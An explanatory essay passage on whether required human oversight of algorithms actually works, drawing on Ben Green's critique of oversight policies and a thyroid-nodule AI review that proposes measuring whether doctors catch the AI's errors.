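The legal requirement for human oversight assumes that the human can do the job. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them. The Dutch officials who reviewed high fraud scores without knowing the reasons for them were in this position. The policies can then make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when it fails.

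A common argument is that a hospital can design oversight and test it like any other part of a system. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI that assesses lumps in the thyroid gland, recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both harmful changes and useful corrections. It also calls for image-quality checks, an AI that declines to answer when a case is unsuitable, and a way to refer doubtful cases to an expert.

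The review describes an experiment that shows why checking only the AI's answer isn't enough. Twenty operators each scanned the same five patients with an AI's help. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few to measure the AI's general accuracy, but a doctor who reviewed only its answers could easily have missed that some answers came from poor scans.

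Green's criticism and this reply are closer than they seem, because he proposed that a government agency should have to show evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. If a hospital's records or drills show that its doctors miss most of the AI's serious errors, naming a doctor as the overseer won't make the system safer. The hospital would need to find a check that catches those errors, limit the AI to cases where its errors do little harm, or stop using it.
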